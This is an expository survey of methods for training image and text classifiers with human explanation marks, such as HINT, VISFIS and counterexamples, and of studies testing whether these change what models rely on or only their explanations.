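*Taking a HINT* (Selvaraju, Lee and colleagues, 2019) presented Human Importance-aware Network Tuning (HINT), a method that encourages reliance on relevant evidence. HINT uses only the order of the gradients, so no one has to specify how large a gradient should be. The researchers applied it mainly to visual question answering, in which a model answers a question about an image. Models often rely on the wording of the question alone. Asked about the colour of some bananas, they may answer "yellow" even if the bananas in the picture are green.

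The human annotations came from an earlier study that showed people a blurred image and a question. People sharpened parts of the image until they could answer, and the parts they sharpened became an attention map. These maps covered 40,554 image-question pairs, about 6% of the dataset.

The model divides each image into regions that may contain objects, and HINT gives each region two scores. The human score compares the average attention inside the region with the average outside it:

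human score = inside / (inside + outside)

If the averages are 0.6 and 0.2, the score is 0.75. The network's score for a region is the sum of the gradients of the correct answer's score with respect to the numbers that describe the region. HINT uses the correct answer even when the model would have chosen a different one, because it is unclear what would count as good evidence for a wrong answer.

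The ranking loss looks at every pair of regions. If the network orders a pair differently from the human map, the loss increases by the difference between the network's two scores. Suppose that the question is whether a batter hit the ball and that there are three regions:

| Region | Human score | Network's score |
|---|---|---|
| Bat | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Ball | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Crowd | 0.2 | 0.8 |

The network ranks the bat above the ball, as people did, so that pair adds nothing to the ranking loss. It wrongly ranks the crowd above the bat, which adds 0.3, and above the ball, which adds 0.7, for a total of 1.0. The full objective is the ranking loss plus the ordinary answer loss, which is multiplied by 10 in the question-answering experiments.

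Selvaraju and colleagues tested HINT on VQA-CP, a version of the dataset in which the most common answers differ between training and test. For questions that begin "What sport", for example, the usual answer might be tennis in training and volleyball in the test. A model that has learned to answer from the wording does badly. The table gives accuracy in percent:

| Model | VQA-CP | Yes/no questions | Number questions | Other questions | Ordinary test |
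|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 39.49 | 45.21 | 11.96 | 42.98 | 62.85 |
| Attention trained on human maps | 39.37 | 43.02 | 11.89 | 45.00 | 63.24 |
| HINT | 46.73 | 67.27 | 10.61 | 45.88 | 63.38 |

The middle row shows the result of applying the same ranking loss, with the same maps, to attention weights instead of gradients. This had almost no effect on overall VQA-CP accuracy. The researchers explain that the layers after the attention layer need not use its output, whereas the gradient depends on those layers too. To check this, they hid regions one at a time and recorded how much the model's score for its answer changed. That change had a correlation of 0.48 with the region's gradient and 0.10 with its attention weight.

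Most of HINT's gain came from yes/no questions, where accuracy rose by 22 percentage points. It rose by three points on "other" questions and fell slightly on questions about numbers. A more even improvement would have been more likely if the model had learned to look at the right objects in general. The gradients' rank correlation with human attention also stayed low, rising from −0.09 to 0.18 on a scale from −1 to 1.

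HINT helped less in training a captioning model. On a test set with unfamiliar combinations of objects, the caption score rose from 0.90 to 0.92, but on the standard test it fell from 1.06 to 1.04. In a separate study, 42 people compared the captioning model's explanations before and after HINT. They found the new explanations more reasonable in 49.9% of cases and the old ones in 33.1%. This comparison measures plausibility, which is close to what HINT trains for.

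A network can also satisfy the ranking loss without using the right regions. Halving all its scores halves the loss without changing their order. A model that ignored the image completely would have gradients of zero everywhere, and so a ranking loss of zero. Only the answer loss would discourage this, but the question's wording often predicts the answer on the training data. The cause of the gains therefore needs a separate check, and *VISFIS* (Ying, Hase and Bansal, 2022) cites a study in which similar improvements persisted with random annotations.

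### Hiding evidence and checking the answer

Ying and colleagues describe four objectives for training with human marks: Sufficiency, Uncertainty, Invariance and Alignment. Two hide part of the input, one compares explanations, and Invariance has a version of each kind. An image of green bananas on a market stall can illustrate all four. Suppose that the image has only two regions, the bananas and the stall, that a person has marked the bananas, and that the only possible answers are "green" and "yellow". The model gives "green" a probability of 0.4 given only the bananas, 0.1 given only the stall and 0.1 given both. It always receives the question as well.

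**Sufficiency** means the model should answer correctly from the marked evidence alone. Training hides the unmarked regions, keeps the label and applies the usual cross-entropy loss. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.4, or 0.92.

**Uncertainty** means that the model should not favour any answer once the marked evidence is gone. Training hides the marked regions and measures how far the output is from equal probabilities, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities are identical. With only the stall visible, the model gives "yellow" a probability of 0.9, and the loss is

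0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.9) + 0.5 × ln(0.5 / 0.1) = 0.51

**Invariance** means that changes to unmarked regions should not change the output. The version that edits inputs compares the model's output for the marked regions alone with its output when a random selection of unmarked regions is also visible. Adding the stall lowers the probability of "green" from 0.4 to 0.1, which gives a KL divergence of 0.31. The other version uses the model's explanation, scaling the attribution map to a length of 1 and summing the absolute scores on unmarked regions. If the map gives the bananas 0.6 and the stall 0.8, the loss is 0.8. This second version is similar to the penalty of Ross and colleagues.

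**Alignment** means that the whole attribution map should resemble the human annotation. Ying and colleagues use cosine similarity, which compares the proportions of two sets of scores and ignores their overall size. If the human scores are (1, 0) and the model's scores are (0.6, 0.8), the similarity is 0.6, and training pushes it towards 1. HINT's ranking loss has the same goal.

The objectives rule out different failures. A model can learn to answer from the bananas alone, which satisfies Sufficiency, and still rely on the stall whenever it is visible. Invariance penalises that reliance. But a model that ignores the image and always answers "yellow" would satisfy the input-editing version of Invariance, because its output never changes. Sufficiency and Uncertainty would both penalise that model.

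Uncertainty is the most debatable of the four as a description of good reasoning. Most bananas are yellow, so "yellow" is a sensible guess when the bananas are hidden. The objective trains the model not to make that guess, which makes sense if the developer wants answers that come from the image, but not if the developer wants the model to be right as often as possible. According to Ying and colleagues, an earlier method went further and trained image classifiers to choose any class except the true one when the important features were missing.

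The models in these experiments receive a list of numbers for each region. To hide a region, Ying and colleagues replaced every number in its list with −1, a value they chose after comparing several options. Such a list does not occur in real images, so a model could learn to recognise the replacement and give uncertain answers only when it appears, while still using a shortcut in complete images. *VISFIS* combines the ordinary label loss with Sufficiency, Uncertainty, Alignment and the explanation version of Invariance, and reports higher accuracy than training on labels alone.

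### Corrections that become new training examples

The methods so far need the marks before training starts. Teso and Kersting (2018), in *Why Should I Trust Interactive Learners?*, proposed collecting them during training, so that people respond to mistakes the model is making. Their method, CAIPI, repeats the following steps:

1. The model trains on a small set of labelled examples.
2. It selects an unlabelled example that is likely to be informative, such as one on which it is uncertain.
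3. It predicts a label, and LIME shows which parts of the example contributed to the prediction.
4. A person checks both the label and the explanation.
5. The program adds the example and any corrections to the training set, and the model trains again.

If the label is wrong, the person only has to correct the label. If the label and the explanation are both right, no correction is needed. In the new case, where the label is right but the explanation is wrong, the person marks the parts that LIME highlighted but that should not matter. The program then makes several copies of the example, changing one of those parts in each copy and keeping the label. Teso and Kersting call these copies counterexamples.

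The two-feature classifier shows why counterexamples work. When both features equal 1, weights of (1, 3) and (4, 0) give the same label loss, 0.018. A counterexample might change the second feature to −1 and keep the label. On this copy, the label loss rises to 2.13 for weights of (1, 3) but stays at 0.018 for (4, 0). Ordinary training can now favour (4, 0) without any explanation loss, because the shortcut no longer agrees with the label.

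Whether the edit removes the shortcut depends on how the program changes the marked part. Teso and Kersting suggest replacing it with random values, an alternative value, or a value from another training example of the same class. The last would fail on Decoy MNIST, where every 7 has a square of the same shade, so replacing the square in one 7 with the square from another would leave the shortcut intact.

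Teso and Kersting tested counterexamples on pictures of clothing with the same kind of grey square. Test accuracy was 48% without corrections, 82% with one counterexample for each training image and 85% with three or five. The gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues also reached 85%. The comparison was not interactive, and it used a simulated annotator who identified the square perfectly in every image. Adding five counterexamples per image also makes the training set six times as large.

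Whether the corrections worked also depended on the model. On the tiny coloured images, they barely affected one support vector machine, because it could fit the counterexamples while still giving weight to both rules. A version that favours few features moved clearly towards the rule the corrections supported.

People do seem to respond to explanations. Teso and Kersting showed 17 students a series of predictions and varied only the explanations. The share who believed that the system had learned the correct rule was 35% without explanations, 65% when the explanations came to match the rule, and 12% when they never matched it. But the students had been told the correct rule, and they made no corrections themselves.

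Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, applied the approach to a shortcut that nobody had deliberately added to the data. They photographed healthy and fungus-infected sugar beet leaves with a camera that captures many more wavelengths than the eye can see. A network told the two apart with 99% accuracy, which seemed suspiciously high because some infected leaves had no visible symptoms. Heat maps showed that, for infected samples, the network was relying on the agar, the nutrient gel under the leaves, which reflected light differently under infected leaves.

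A plant biologist decided that the background was never a valid reason for a diagnosis, so the researchers marked the leaf in each image and used Ross and colleagues' loss function to penalise reliance on everything else. They applied it to one of the network's later layers instead of to individual pixels. Afterwards, the heat maps covered the leaves and often the disease spots. Accuracy fell to 95%, as expected if the network had lost a cue that also worked in the test images.

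There was no test set without the shortcut, so the researchers replaced the background in the test images with an average colour. When they took the average from the background of the training images, accuracy was 81% for the original network and 87% for the corrected one. When they took it from whole images, the original network did no better than guessing, at 50%, while the corrected one reached 82%. This is more realistic evidence than Decoy MNIST provides, although the altered images are artificial too. None of the settings they tried fully stopped a second network, trained on ordinary colour photographs, from using the background.

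The beet experiment needed much less human judgement than its thousands of marked pixels suggest. The biologist made one decision about the background, and the researchers applied it to every image, so she did not assess each explanation separately. This works when the wrong evidence is always in the same kind of place, but not when the same object is relevant in one image and irrelevant in another.

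People can also redraw a heat map instead of only rejecting parts of it. In *Aligning Eyes between Humans and Deep Neural Network through Interactive Attention Alignment* (2022), annotators did this for a model that classified people in photographs as male or female and sometimes relied on objects such as bicycles. They judged both whether each prediction was right and whether its heat map was reasonable. Training on cases with unreasonable heat maps improved later heat maps more than training only on wrong predictions did. A team that reviews only wrong predictions would miss correct ones made for bad reasons.

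### Constraining the explanation or changing the evidence

A gradient penalty and a counterexample can use the same annotation, but the penalty trains the network to keep its output stable under tiny changes to the marked feature, while the counterexample trains it to give the right answer after a larger change.

*Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations* (Heo, Piratla and colleagues, 2023) shows that the penalty applies only at the training examples, and a function can be flat at each of them while changing in between, like a staircase. The squares in the Decoy MNIST training images have only ten shades, one for each digit. In principle, a network could give a different output for each shade and still have a gradient of zero at all ten. The explanation loss would then be zero even though the network was still using the square.

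The recovery in accuracy that Ross and colleagues reported suggests that their network did not do this. But Heo and colleagues produced a similar effect in a small network with two input features, one of them a shortcut. After training with the gradient penalty, the network ignored the shortcut very close to every training point, but the boundary between its two classes still curved with the shortcut's value. Strong weight regularisation straightened the boundary by making the function smoother overall, which can reduce accuracy because it also limits how the network responds to relevant features.

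They instead change the marked features during training and require the model to predict the correct label throughout. One version adds random noise. Another searches for the change that harms the prediction most, and a third calculates bounds on the output for all changes up to a certain size. On the small example, the third version produced a nearly straight boundary without extra regularisation.

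Changing the inputs works less well when there are many irrelevant features. Heo and colleagues show this with a linear model that predicts a number. Each of D shortcut features equals the right answer exactly, while the one relevant feature equals the answer plus an error with variance 1/K. If training adds independent noise with variance 1 to every shortcut, the best weight for the relevant feature is K / (D + K). For K = 10, this is 0.91 with one shortcut but only 0.1 with 90. Averaging many shortcuts cancels most of the noise, so the average still predicts the answer well. A gradient penalty does not have this problem, and Heo and colleagues got their best results by combining the two approaches. They report error rates 20% to 90% lower than the best earlier method.

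Counterexamples work with any model, including those whose gradients can't be calculated. But unlike the gradient penalty, they require someone to decide what a sensible change to the input looks like. Replacing a grey square with random pixels may be fine, but replacing a word at random can make a sentence meaningless or change its correct label.

Neither approach can correct for a mark in the wrong place. *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior* (2022) considers incomplete marks that cover only the lower half of the square in Decoy MNIST, and arbitrary marks that cover neither the square nor the digit. With an incomplete mark, the network can still use the upper half of the square, which has the same shade, whether training penalises reliance on the lower half or adds counterexamples that randomise it.

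Hong, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *From Attribution to Action*, argue that human masks are expensive and sometimes inaccurate, and that masks from a general-purpose image segmentation model may highlight the wrong objects. Their system, ALIGN, instead trains a second network to produce the masks. This network learns to choose regions that let the classifier recognise the correct class, and whose removal makes the classifier less confident. The classifier then learns to match its heat maps to these masks. They report that ALIGN was more accurate than six other methods, including on images from new sources.

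The masks in ALIGN resemble human marks but do not contain the same information. The second network learns which regions predict the label, and a shortcut predicts the label by definition. On Decoy MNIST, this network could select the grey square. A person who marks the digit knows that the square has nothing to do with the task, and that information is not in the training data.

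## Whether the model changes what it relies on, or only its explanation

HINT raised accuracy on a test in which the usual answers had changed, and its attribution maps moved closer to human ones. The model may have become more accurate because it learned to use the right parts of the image. But adding any second term to the loss changes how a network trains, and that change might help on a particular test regardless of which parts people marked. Researchers can check this by training the same model on deliberately wrong marks.

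### Wrong marks that worked as well as human ones

Shrestha, Kafle and Kanan (2020), in *A negative case analysis of visual grounding methods for VQA*, ran this check on HINT and on Self-Critical Reasoning (SCR), a similar method that only separates important regions from unimportant ones. They took a model already trained to answer questions about images from labels alone and trained it further on the questions with human annotations. They repeated this with two kinds of wrong annotation. For inverted maps, they subtracted each region's importance score from 1, so the regions that people looked at most became the least important. For random maps, they gave each region a random score between 0 and 1. In one version, the random scores changed on every pass through the data, so the model could learn nothing consistent from them.

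The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over five runs. VQA-CP is the dataset with the changed answers, and VQA v2 is the standard one.

| Version | VQA-CP, training | VQA-CP, test | VQA v2, held-out questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 84.0 | 40.1 | 64.4 |
| HINT, human maps | 73.9 | 48.2 | 61.3 |
| HINT, inverted maps | 71.2 | 48.0 | 60.3 |
| HINT, fixed random maps | 72.0 | 48.1 | 59.5 |
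| HINT, changing random maps | 71.9 | 48.1 | 59.4 |
| Penalty without annotations | 78.0 | 48.9 | 62.6 |

SCR scored 49.1% or 49.2% on the VQA-CP test with every kind of annotation. None of the differences between human, inverted and random annotations was statistically significant. HINT with human maps and HINT with wrong maps were both right or both wrong on 90% to 92% of the test questions, while each agreed with the original model on at most 84%.

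Shrestha and colleagues attribute the gains to regularisation, which is anything in training that stops a network from fitting the training data too closely. On VQA-CP, a network that fits the data closely tends to give the training set's usual answers, so almost any disturbance that weakens this tendency could help. The other results fit this account. HINT lowered accuracy on the training questions by at least ten percentage points, and also on VQA v2, where the usual answers still work. A model that had learned to look at the right objects should have lost little accuracy on either. Selvaraju and colleagues had reported a small gain on VQA v2, but Shrestha and colleagues could reproduce one only by continuing to train on the whole dataset instead of just the annotated questions.

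One test of the explanation used a penalty that needs no annotations. It adds a second loss that treats every possible answer as wrong, so the model is penalized even when it is right. With this loss applied to a fixed 1% of the training questions, the model scored 48.9%, slightly more than HINT with human maps. If a question's wording alone suggests "yes" with probability q, the combined loss is lowest when the model gives "yes" a score of q/2. Halving every score leaves the ranking of the answers unchanged, so the gain must come from how the extra loss disturbs the network during training. One plausible hypothesis is that the network forgets the usual answers, but the experiment doesn't show whether it does.

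Human annotation modestly shifted what the models were sensitive to, but it made them no more accurate than random annotation did. Shrestha and colleagues counted the correct answers for which the region that most influenced the model was not among the three most relevant regions. These were less common with human maps than with wrong ones, but they still made up 70% of HINT's correct answers and 80% of SCR's.

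### Gains that depended on the right marks

Ying and colleagues took up this challenge two years later. They tested VISFIS, which combines their four objectives, on three datasets, each with an ordinary test and one in which the common answers had shifted. As a control, they trained the same method on random marks. A second comparison used no marks at all and simply hid random regions during training. The table gives accuracy on the shifted tests, in percent:

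| Dataset | Labels only | Random regions hidden | VISFIS | VISFIS with random marks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLEVR-XAI (computer-generated scenes) | 36.80 | 39.08 | 43.78 | 33.28 |
| GQA (photographs) | 31.80 | 31.65 | 34.88 | 29.93 |
| VQA-HAT (photographs) | 28.76 | 29.34 | 31.21 | 27.51 |

VISFIS also raised accuracy on the ordinary tests, by 1.2 to 3.0 points over training on labels alone, so its gains do not look like the trade-off that Shrestha and colleagues found. Random marks lowered accuracy on every test. In the same experiments, HINT's ranking loss did not significantly beat training without marks, which agrees with the earlier negative result.

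Only VQA-HAT uses marks that people made by hand for the task, and the improvement there was 2.45 points over labels only and 1.87 over hiding random regions. The largest gain came from CLEVR-XAI, whose marks are exact because a program generated both the scenes and the masks. Random marks are a harsh control because training a model to answer from arbitrary regions, and to be uncertain when given the relevant ones, does harm. The ten-point gap between the last two columns for CLEVR-XAI therefore overstates what correct marks contribute. When Ying and colleagues used only the objective of answering from the marked regions, accuracy rose by 4.11 points over labels only. Hiding random regions, which requires no annotation, gave 2.28 of those points.

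VISFIS does not seem to work by making the model's explanations more like human ones. Ying and colleagues measured plausibility as the rank correlation between the model's scores for the regions and the human scores, multiplied by 100. For the CLEVR-XAI model, plausibility was 28.8 after ordinary training on labels and 22.7 after VISFIS, which produced the most accurate model. Training only on agreement with the marks raised plausibility to 37.2 and accuracy to 41.61%. But training only on hidden-region inputs raised accuracy almost as much, to 40.91%, while plausibility fell to 16.3.

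Ying and colleagues argue that the relationship depends on faithfulness, which they measured with two standard tests. Sufficiency is how far the model's probability for its answer falls when only the regions with the highest attribution scores remain visible, and it should be small. (Sufficiency here is a property of an explanation, not the training objective of the same name.) Comprehensiveness is how far the probability falls when those regions are hidden, and it should be large. For example, if the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.85 in the first test and from 0.9 to 0.3 in the second, sufficiency is 0.05 and comprehensiveness is 0.6. The researchers averaged both measures over the top 10%, 25% and 50% of regions.

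They then examined four million predictions. Across models, the average plausibility of explanations was only weakly correlated with accuracy (0.14, with a margin of error of 0.19). For individual predictions with faithful explanations, the relationship was strong. About 90% of these predictions were correct when the explanation was as plausible as possible, compared with about 12.5% when it was as implausible as possible. For unfaithful explanations, plausibility was essentially unrelated to accuracy. These findings are correlational, and the analysis cannot rule out that easy questions might produce both correct answers and plausible explanations.

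In the same paper, Ying and colleagues found that three tests of a model's reasoning did not improve predictions of its accuracy on shifted data, which developers often cannot measure in advance. The tests were accuracy when the model sees only the marked regions, confidence when it sees only the unmarked ones, and stability when unmarked regions change. Accuracy on ordinary test data had a correlation of 0.863 with accuracy on shifted data, and adding the three tests changed this to 0.852. Adding the model's average confidence raised it to 0.907, but that did not hold for the second type of model they studied. They conclude that the three properties are still reasonable to want in a model, but that they cannot recommend them as predictors of accuracy on shifted data.

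### Three shortcuts and four measures

Most earlier studies looked at one kind of shortcut and one or two measures. Dembinsky and colleagues varied both in a single experiment, using images in which they controlled every element. Each image shows an item of clothing from Fashion-MNIST, a standard collection of small grey pictures, pasted onto a photograph from another standard collection. The task is to name the item, and the item's outline serves as the human mark.

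They planted three shortcuts in separate versions of the dataset: a coloured square in the upper left corner, a type of background scene that went with the class (shoes might usually appear in front of ships, for example), and a colour cast over the whole image. The shortcut matched the class in 50%, 80% or 95% of the training images. For a test without a useful shortcut, the researchers used a 10% match rate, which is what chance would give with ten classes.

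They trained two kinds of network: ResNet18, a standard convolutional network, starting from random weights, and a vision transformer pretrained on a large image collection. They tried each of the four VISFIS objectives separately on both. Sufficiency (training on the item alone) and Uncertainty edit the images, while Invariance and Alignment constrain the input gradients.

They evaluated every network in four ways:

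- **Accuracy without the shortcut.** This is the share of correct answers when the square, background or tint is random.
- **Reliance.** The researchers showed the network the item alone and then the shortcut alone, and subtracted the second accuracy from the first. A network that scores 50% on items and 80% on shortcuts gets −30 points.
- **Plausibility.** Their main measure is the share of the attribution map's total score that falls inside the item's outline. They calculated it for six attribution methods, including some that played no part in training.
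- **Faithfulness.** They replaced the pixels with the highest scores first, then repeated this starting with the lowest scores, and checked at each step whether the network kept its original answer. A faithful map makes the answer change early in the first case and late in the second. Early steps count most. With 20 steps, a difference at the first counts about six times as much as one at the tenth.

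Sufficiency gave the clearest gains in accuracy without the shortcut, averaging up to 4.8 percentage points. Invariance and Alignment, the two objectives that constrain the explanation, raised this accuracy by at most 1.6 points on average. They improved plausibility more, raising the share of the map inside the item by up to 14 points on average, while Sufficiency raised that share only modestly. Uncertainty was the least reliable of the four objectives and rarely improved accuracy.

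The gains in accuracy depended on the type and strength of the shortcut. Sufficiency helped most with the square and with strongly predictive backgrounds, because an image that shows only the item contains neither. In these settings, the reliance test also showed higher accuracy on items alone and less reliance on the shortcut. The improvements were smaller and less regular with a colour cast, which covers the item too and so remains when the item is shown alone. None of the objectives helped much when the shortcut was weak or absent, because there was little to correct. The transformer had a stronger baseline and less room for improvement, but the researchers report the same overall pattern.

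Maps became more plausible mainly for methods related to the one used in training. Input gradients and two other gradient-based methods improved, while methods that cover parts of the image, such as LIME, improved less. If the networks had come to depend on the item, maps from the covering methods should have shown this too.

Faithfulness did not always improve with accuracy and reliance on the item. With backgrounds that matched the class 95% of the time, Sufficiency made ResNet18 more accurate and more reliant on the item, yet faithfulness fell for all six attribution methods. For the square at 95%, combining all four objectives improved accuracy, reliance and plausibility, but faithfulness still fell. Dembinsky and colleagues suggest that training had moved the explanation towards the item further than it had moved the network's behaviour, so the map left out some of the network's remaining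 sensitivity to other things. The combination was also not reliably better than the individual objectives, in contrast to what Ying and colleagues had found.

These figures are probably optimistic. For each objective and dataset, the researchers trained networks with five values of λ and reported the one with the highest accuracy on the test without the shortcut. Someone with a real medical dataset may have no images without the shortcut, and so couldn't choose λ this way. Picking the best of five noisy results can also make an objective that does nothing appear to give a small gain, which matters when the reported gain is 1.6 points. An appendix describes tuning λ on a validation set instead, so the exact procedure is uncertain. The comparison may also put Invariance at a disadvantage, because its loss was often smaller than the classification loss, by up to a factor of a hundred, whereas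 Ross and colleagues recommended making the two roughly equal. Dembinsky and colleagues reply that small values of λ already changed the explanations and that larger ones added little.

### The same question in text

The first results on text were more hopeful. In *ER-TEST*, Joshi, Chan and colleagues (2022) tested whether explanation losses help language models on data unlike their training data. They trained a model to classify short film reviews as positive or negative, using several attribution methods and six ways of measuring disagreement with human rationales, then tested it on product, restaurant and film reviews from other datasets. No version was significantly better than training on labels alone on the original dataset, but many were significantly better on the unseen ones. With a loss on attention weights, accuracy rose from 90.7% to 92.2% on product reviews, from 92.1% to 94.8%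 on restaurant reviews, and from 89.8% to 96.2% on long film reviews. The last gain is uncertain because there were only three training runs, and the ordinary model's results on that dataset had a standard deviation of 6.8 points.

Joshi and colleagues also used contrast sets, in which someone has edited a review just enough to change its verdict. A model passes only if it classifies the original and every edited version correctly. This comes closer to testing what the model relies on, because a model that uses the wrong words will often misclassify an edited version. The pass rate for film reviews rose from 74% to 81%, but on natural language inference it hardly moved from 17%, even though accuracy on an unseen dataset had improved.

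Joshi and colleagues replaced the human rationales with a general list of words that express feelings, and marked those words wherever they appeared. On unseen datasets, this often worked as well as marking each review by hand, and sometimes better. On long film reviews, a gradient-based loss reached 95.8% with the word list and 95.5% with hand marking. The word list did worse on artificial sentences that test particular skills, such as handling typing errors or names. So part of the benefit came from a rule that a person could write once, like the biologist's decision about the beet leaves.

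None of this establishes that the models relied more on the marked words. Ferreira, Titov and Aziz (2024), in *Explanation Regularisation through the Lens of Attributions*, checked this with the same type of model and the same film reviews. They trained the model with one attribution method and then examined it with others. If the model relies more on the marked words, all reasonable methods should show it.

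Their plausibility score is the percent chance that a randomly chosen marked word ranks above a randomly chosen unmarked one, so random scores would give 50. Attention rollout combines the attention weights of all layers. Input × gradient multiplies the input by its gradient, and DecompX follows each word's contribution through the network.

| Training | Top-layer attention | Attention rollout | Input × gradient | DecompX |
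|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels only | 35.6 | 27.9 | 50.7 | 57.5 |
| With attention loss | 78.6 | 27.9 | 50.6 | 57.8 |
| Attention loss forced to be low | 87.6 | 28.2 | 51.5 | 56.8 |
| Rollout loss forced to be low | 63.2 | 89.1 | 67.6 | 81.3 |

The attention loss more than doubled the score for top-layer attention but barely changed the scores for the other three methods. Attention changed only in the top layer, where the loss applied. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the model had learned to satisfy the loss by confining its use of unmarked words to the lower layers, which the loss did not cover. Accuracy on unseen datasets still rose by between 0.2 and 2.1 points. Much of this improvement came from fewer training runs turning out badly, which again looks more like regularisation than better reasoning.

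They could make the model rely on the marked words, but only by changing the training problem. In the last two rows of the table, training minimises the classification loss while keeping the explanation loss below a fixed limit, close to the lowest value they could reach. When they applied the explanation loss to attention rollout, which covers all the layers, every attribution method gave more weight to the marked words. But the F1 score, which is close to accuracy here, fell from 94.4% to 91.1% on the original dataset and by about 1.5 to 2.5 points on the four unseen ones. When they applied the loss to input × gradient instead, the F1 score on one unseen dataset fell to 75.8%, with large differences between runs.

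This result is awkward for the theory behind explanation losses, which holds that relying on the right words makes a model robust. One possible reason is that the marks leave out useful evidence, as the highlights of Zaidan and colleagues did. These marks came from a rule applied to older phrase-by-phrase ratings, which may have made them worse. Ferreira and colleagues studied one task and one model, so the trade-off could be milder elsewhere. In the SNLI experiment of Stacey and colleagues, human marks raised accuracy and shuffled marks lowered it, which is hard to explain by regularisation alone.

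A broader comparison suggests that success varies a lot. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2025), in *Learning from Sufficient Rationales*, added an attention loss to four small language models on 14 versions of text classification tasks. The loss raised the average score in 27 of the 56 combinations of model and task version. Only about ten of those gains were dependable by the researchers' own test of consistency, which they caution rests on three runs each, and half of those were BERT's. The best result again came in an unfamiliar setting, where BERT had to recognise arguments about topics it had not seen in training. Its score rose by 14%, compared with 1% on familiar topics.

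Kamp and colleagues also found that sufficiency did not predict which human rationales would help in training. They measured it by comparing a model's confidence in the correct label on the full text with its confidence on the highlighted words alone. A small difference should mean that the highlights contain what matters, and so would make good training material, but it did not predict that a rationale would help. For most models, the texts with a large difference were the ones that the model classified correctly. This may be partly arithmetic, since a model that is confident in the right answer has more confidence to lose when most of the text is removed.

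*Machine Learning from Explanations* (2025) offers more favourable evidence. It planted misleading features in the training data and tested on data without them. The models trained on explanations were the most accurate on every dataset and at every sample size tested. Like the grey-square experiment by Ross and colleagues, this shows that annotations can steer a model away from a shortcut that someone already knows about.

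### Why agreement can improve on its own

The arithmetic of the total loss explains much of this. Suppose that one network uses a shortcut and has a prediction loss of 0.10 on the training data, while another ignores the shortcut and has a prediction loss of 0.25. If the attribution map covers only one layer, both networks can arrange that layer to match the human marks, and both reach an explanation loss of, say, 0.02. The totals are then

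with the shortcut: 0.10 + 0.02λ

without the shortcut: 0.25 + 0.02λ

The first is lower for every λ. Increasing the weight on the explanation loss cannot help, because that loss is the same for both networks.

Now suppose the map covers the whole network, and the network with the shortcut cannot get its explanation loss below 0.30. Its total loss becomes 0.10 + 0.30λ, and the network without the shortcut has the lower total once λ is above about 0.54. The annotation can now change behaviour, but the resulting network fits the training labels less well. When developers tune λ on ordinary validation data, that worse fit counts against larger values. Similarly, when Ferreira and colleagues chose settings by classification performance, the rollout loss stayed far above the minimum they knew to be possible.

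Input gradients cover the whole network, but Dembinsky and colleagues found only small changes in behaviour when they constrained them. Heo and colleagues showed that a network can satisfy a gradient penalty and still use the shortcut. This is harder when the training method edits the inputs. If an image shows only a shoe, the network has no background to use, and the ordinary label loss penalises it for failing to recognise the shoe.

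Dembinsky and colleagues compare the problem to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being reliable once it becomes a target. In a network trained on labels alone, agreement with human marks is some evidence of what the network uses, if the map is faithful. Training on agreement weakens that evidence, because gradient descent can lower the loss by changing only the map. Dembinsky and colleagues expect the same problem with language models that write out their reasons.

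The people who supply the marks cannot tell from the maps after training whether the model has changed what it relies on or only its explanation, because the maps would match their marks in both cases.

### What a convincing study needs

A study that claims to have changed what a model relies on should, as Shrestha and colleagues did, repeat its training with random marks, using the same number of annotated examples and tuning λ just as carefully. Random marks can themselves be harmful, so the study also needs a strong baseline without annotations, such as hiding random regions or a simple penalty on confidence. Shrestha and colleagues also recommend reporting accuracy on the training data. A large drop suggests that the model has lost something it had learned, which may improve results on one test and worsen them on another.

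The test data should break the link between the shortcut and the label. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) describes an extreme case in which every landbird in the training pictures appears on land and every waterbird on water. Any preference for the bird over the background must then come from something other than the labels. Pictures with the opposite pairing show whether the model relies on the bird or the background. The researchers should choose λ without looking at the final test, and say whether the data they used to choose it would be available to someone who did not already know the shortcut.

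A model can answer questions correctly on a shifted test without relying on the relevant parts of the image. *On the Role of Visual Grounding in VQA* (Reich and Schultz, 2024) checked for this. On one such test, built by changing how common each answer was, a standard model got 44.6% of the questions right, but in about two-thirds of those cases its answer did not properly depend on the relevant regions. Changing how common the answers are removes one shortcut, but models can find others. Reich and Schultz point out that accuracy on shifted data and use of the right regions can each improve without the other.

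For that reason, a study should also test the model on the shortcut alone. A network that can name the item of clothing from a coloured square on a blank background is using the square, whatever its attribution map looks like. The study should test the model on the item alone as well, because a network that has stopped recognising anything would also do badly on squares. These inputs need careful preparation, since a gap in the shape of a shoe still shows that there was a shoe. When Dembinsky and colleagues removed an item during training, they avoided this problem by covering it with a circle.

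Words are harder to isolate, because a review reduced to a single word is unlike anything the model was trained on. *UNMASK* (2026) instead uses real texts that contain the suspected cue but whose correct label contradicts it. For example, to test whether a classifier treats "Oscar" as a sign of a good review, one would collect negative reviews containing the word and check whether the classifier labels them positive more often than negative reviews without it. Negative reviews that mention an Oscar might differ in other ways, perhaps by being more mixed, so *UNMASK* uses this comparison only to choose which cues to test further by altering the texts.

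## Written explanations and labelled reasoning steps

A written reason could in principle teach a model more than a highlight, because it can supply missing facts or state a rule that covers many inputs. *When Can Models Learn From Explanations* (Hase and Bansal, 2021) sorts the ways of training on written reasons into three groups. The reason can be an extra input, a target the model must produce, or a prior, which is information about what a good model looks like. In practice, a prior usually means rules or features derived from the reason.

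### Three uses of one written reason

The e-SNLI dataset contains the SNLI sentence pairs and the reasons annotators wrote for the labels. In one pair, the premise describes a baby who decides to try the guitar, and the hypothesis is "A blonde baby." The label is neutral because the premise doesn't mention hair colour. The annotator's reason is "Not all babies are blonde."

A developer can use the reason as an input by adding it to the pair and training the model to predict "neutral" from all three sentences. But a new pair has no written reason. Asking a person for one would be expensive, and the reason would often reveal the label, since a sentence of the form "not all X are Y" already suggests "neutral". The model might then seem more accurate only because a person had worked out the answer. Retrieval avoids this by searching the reasons people wrote for training examples and giving the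 model the most relevant ones. If a new premise is about a man and the hypothesis is that he is tall, the reason about blonde babies might help, because it also concerns a detail the premise doesn't specify.

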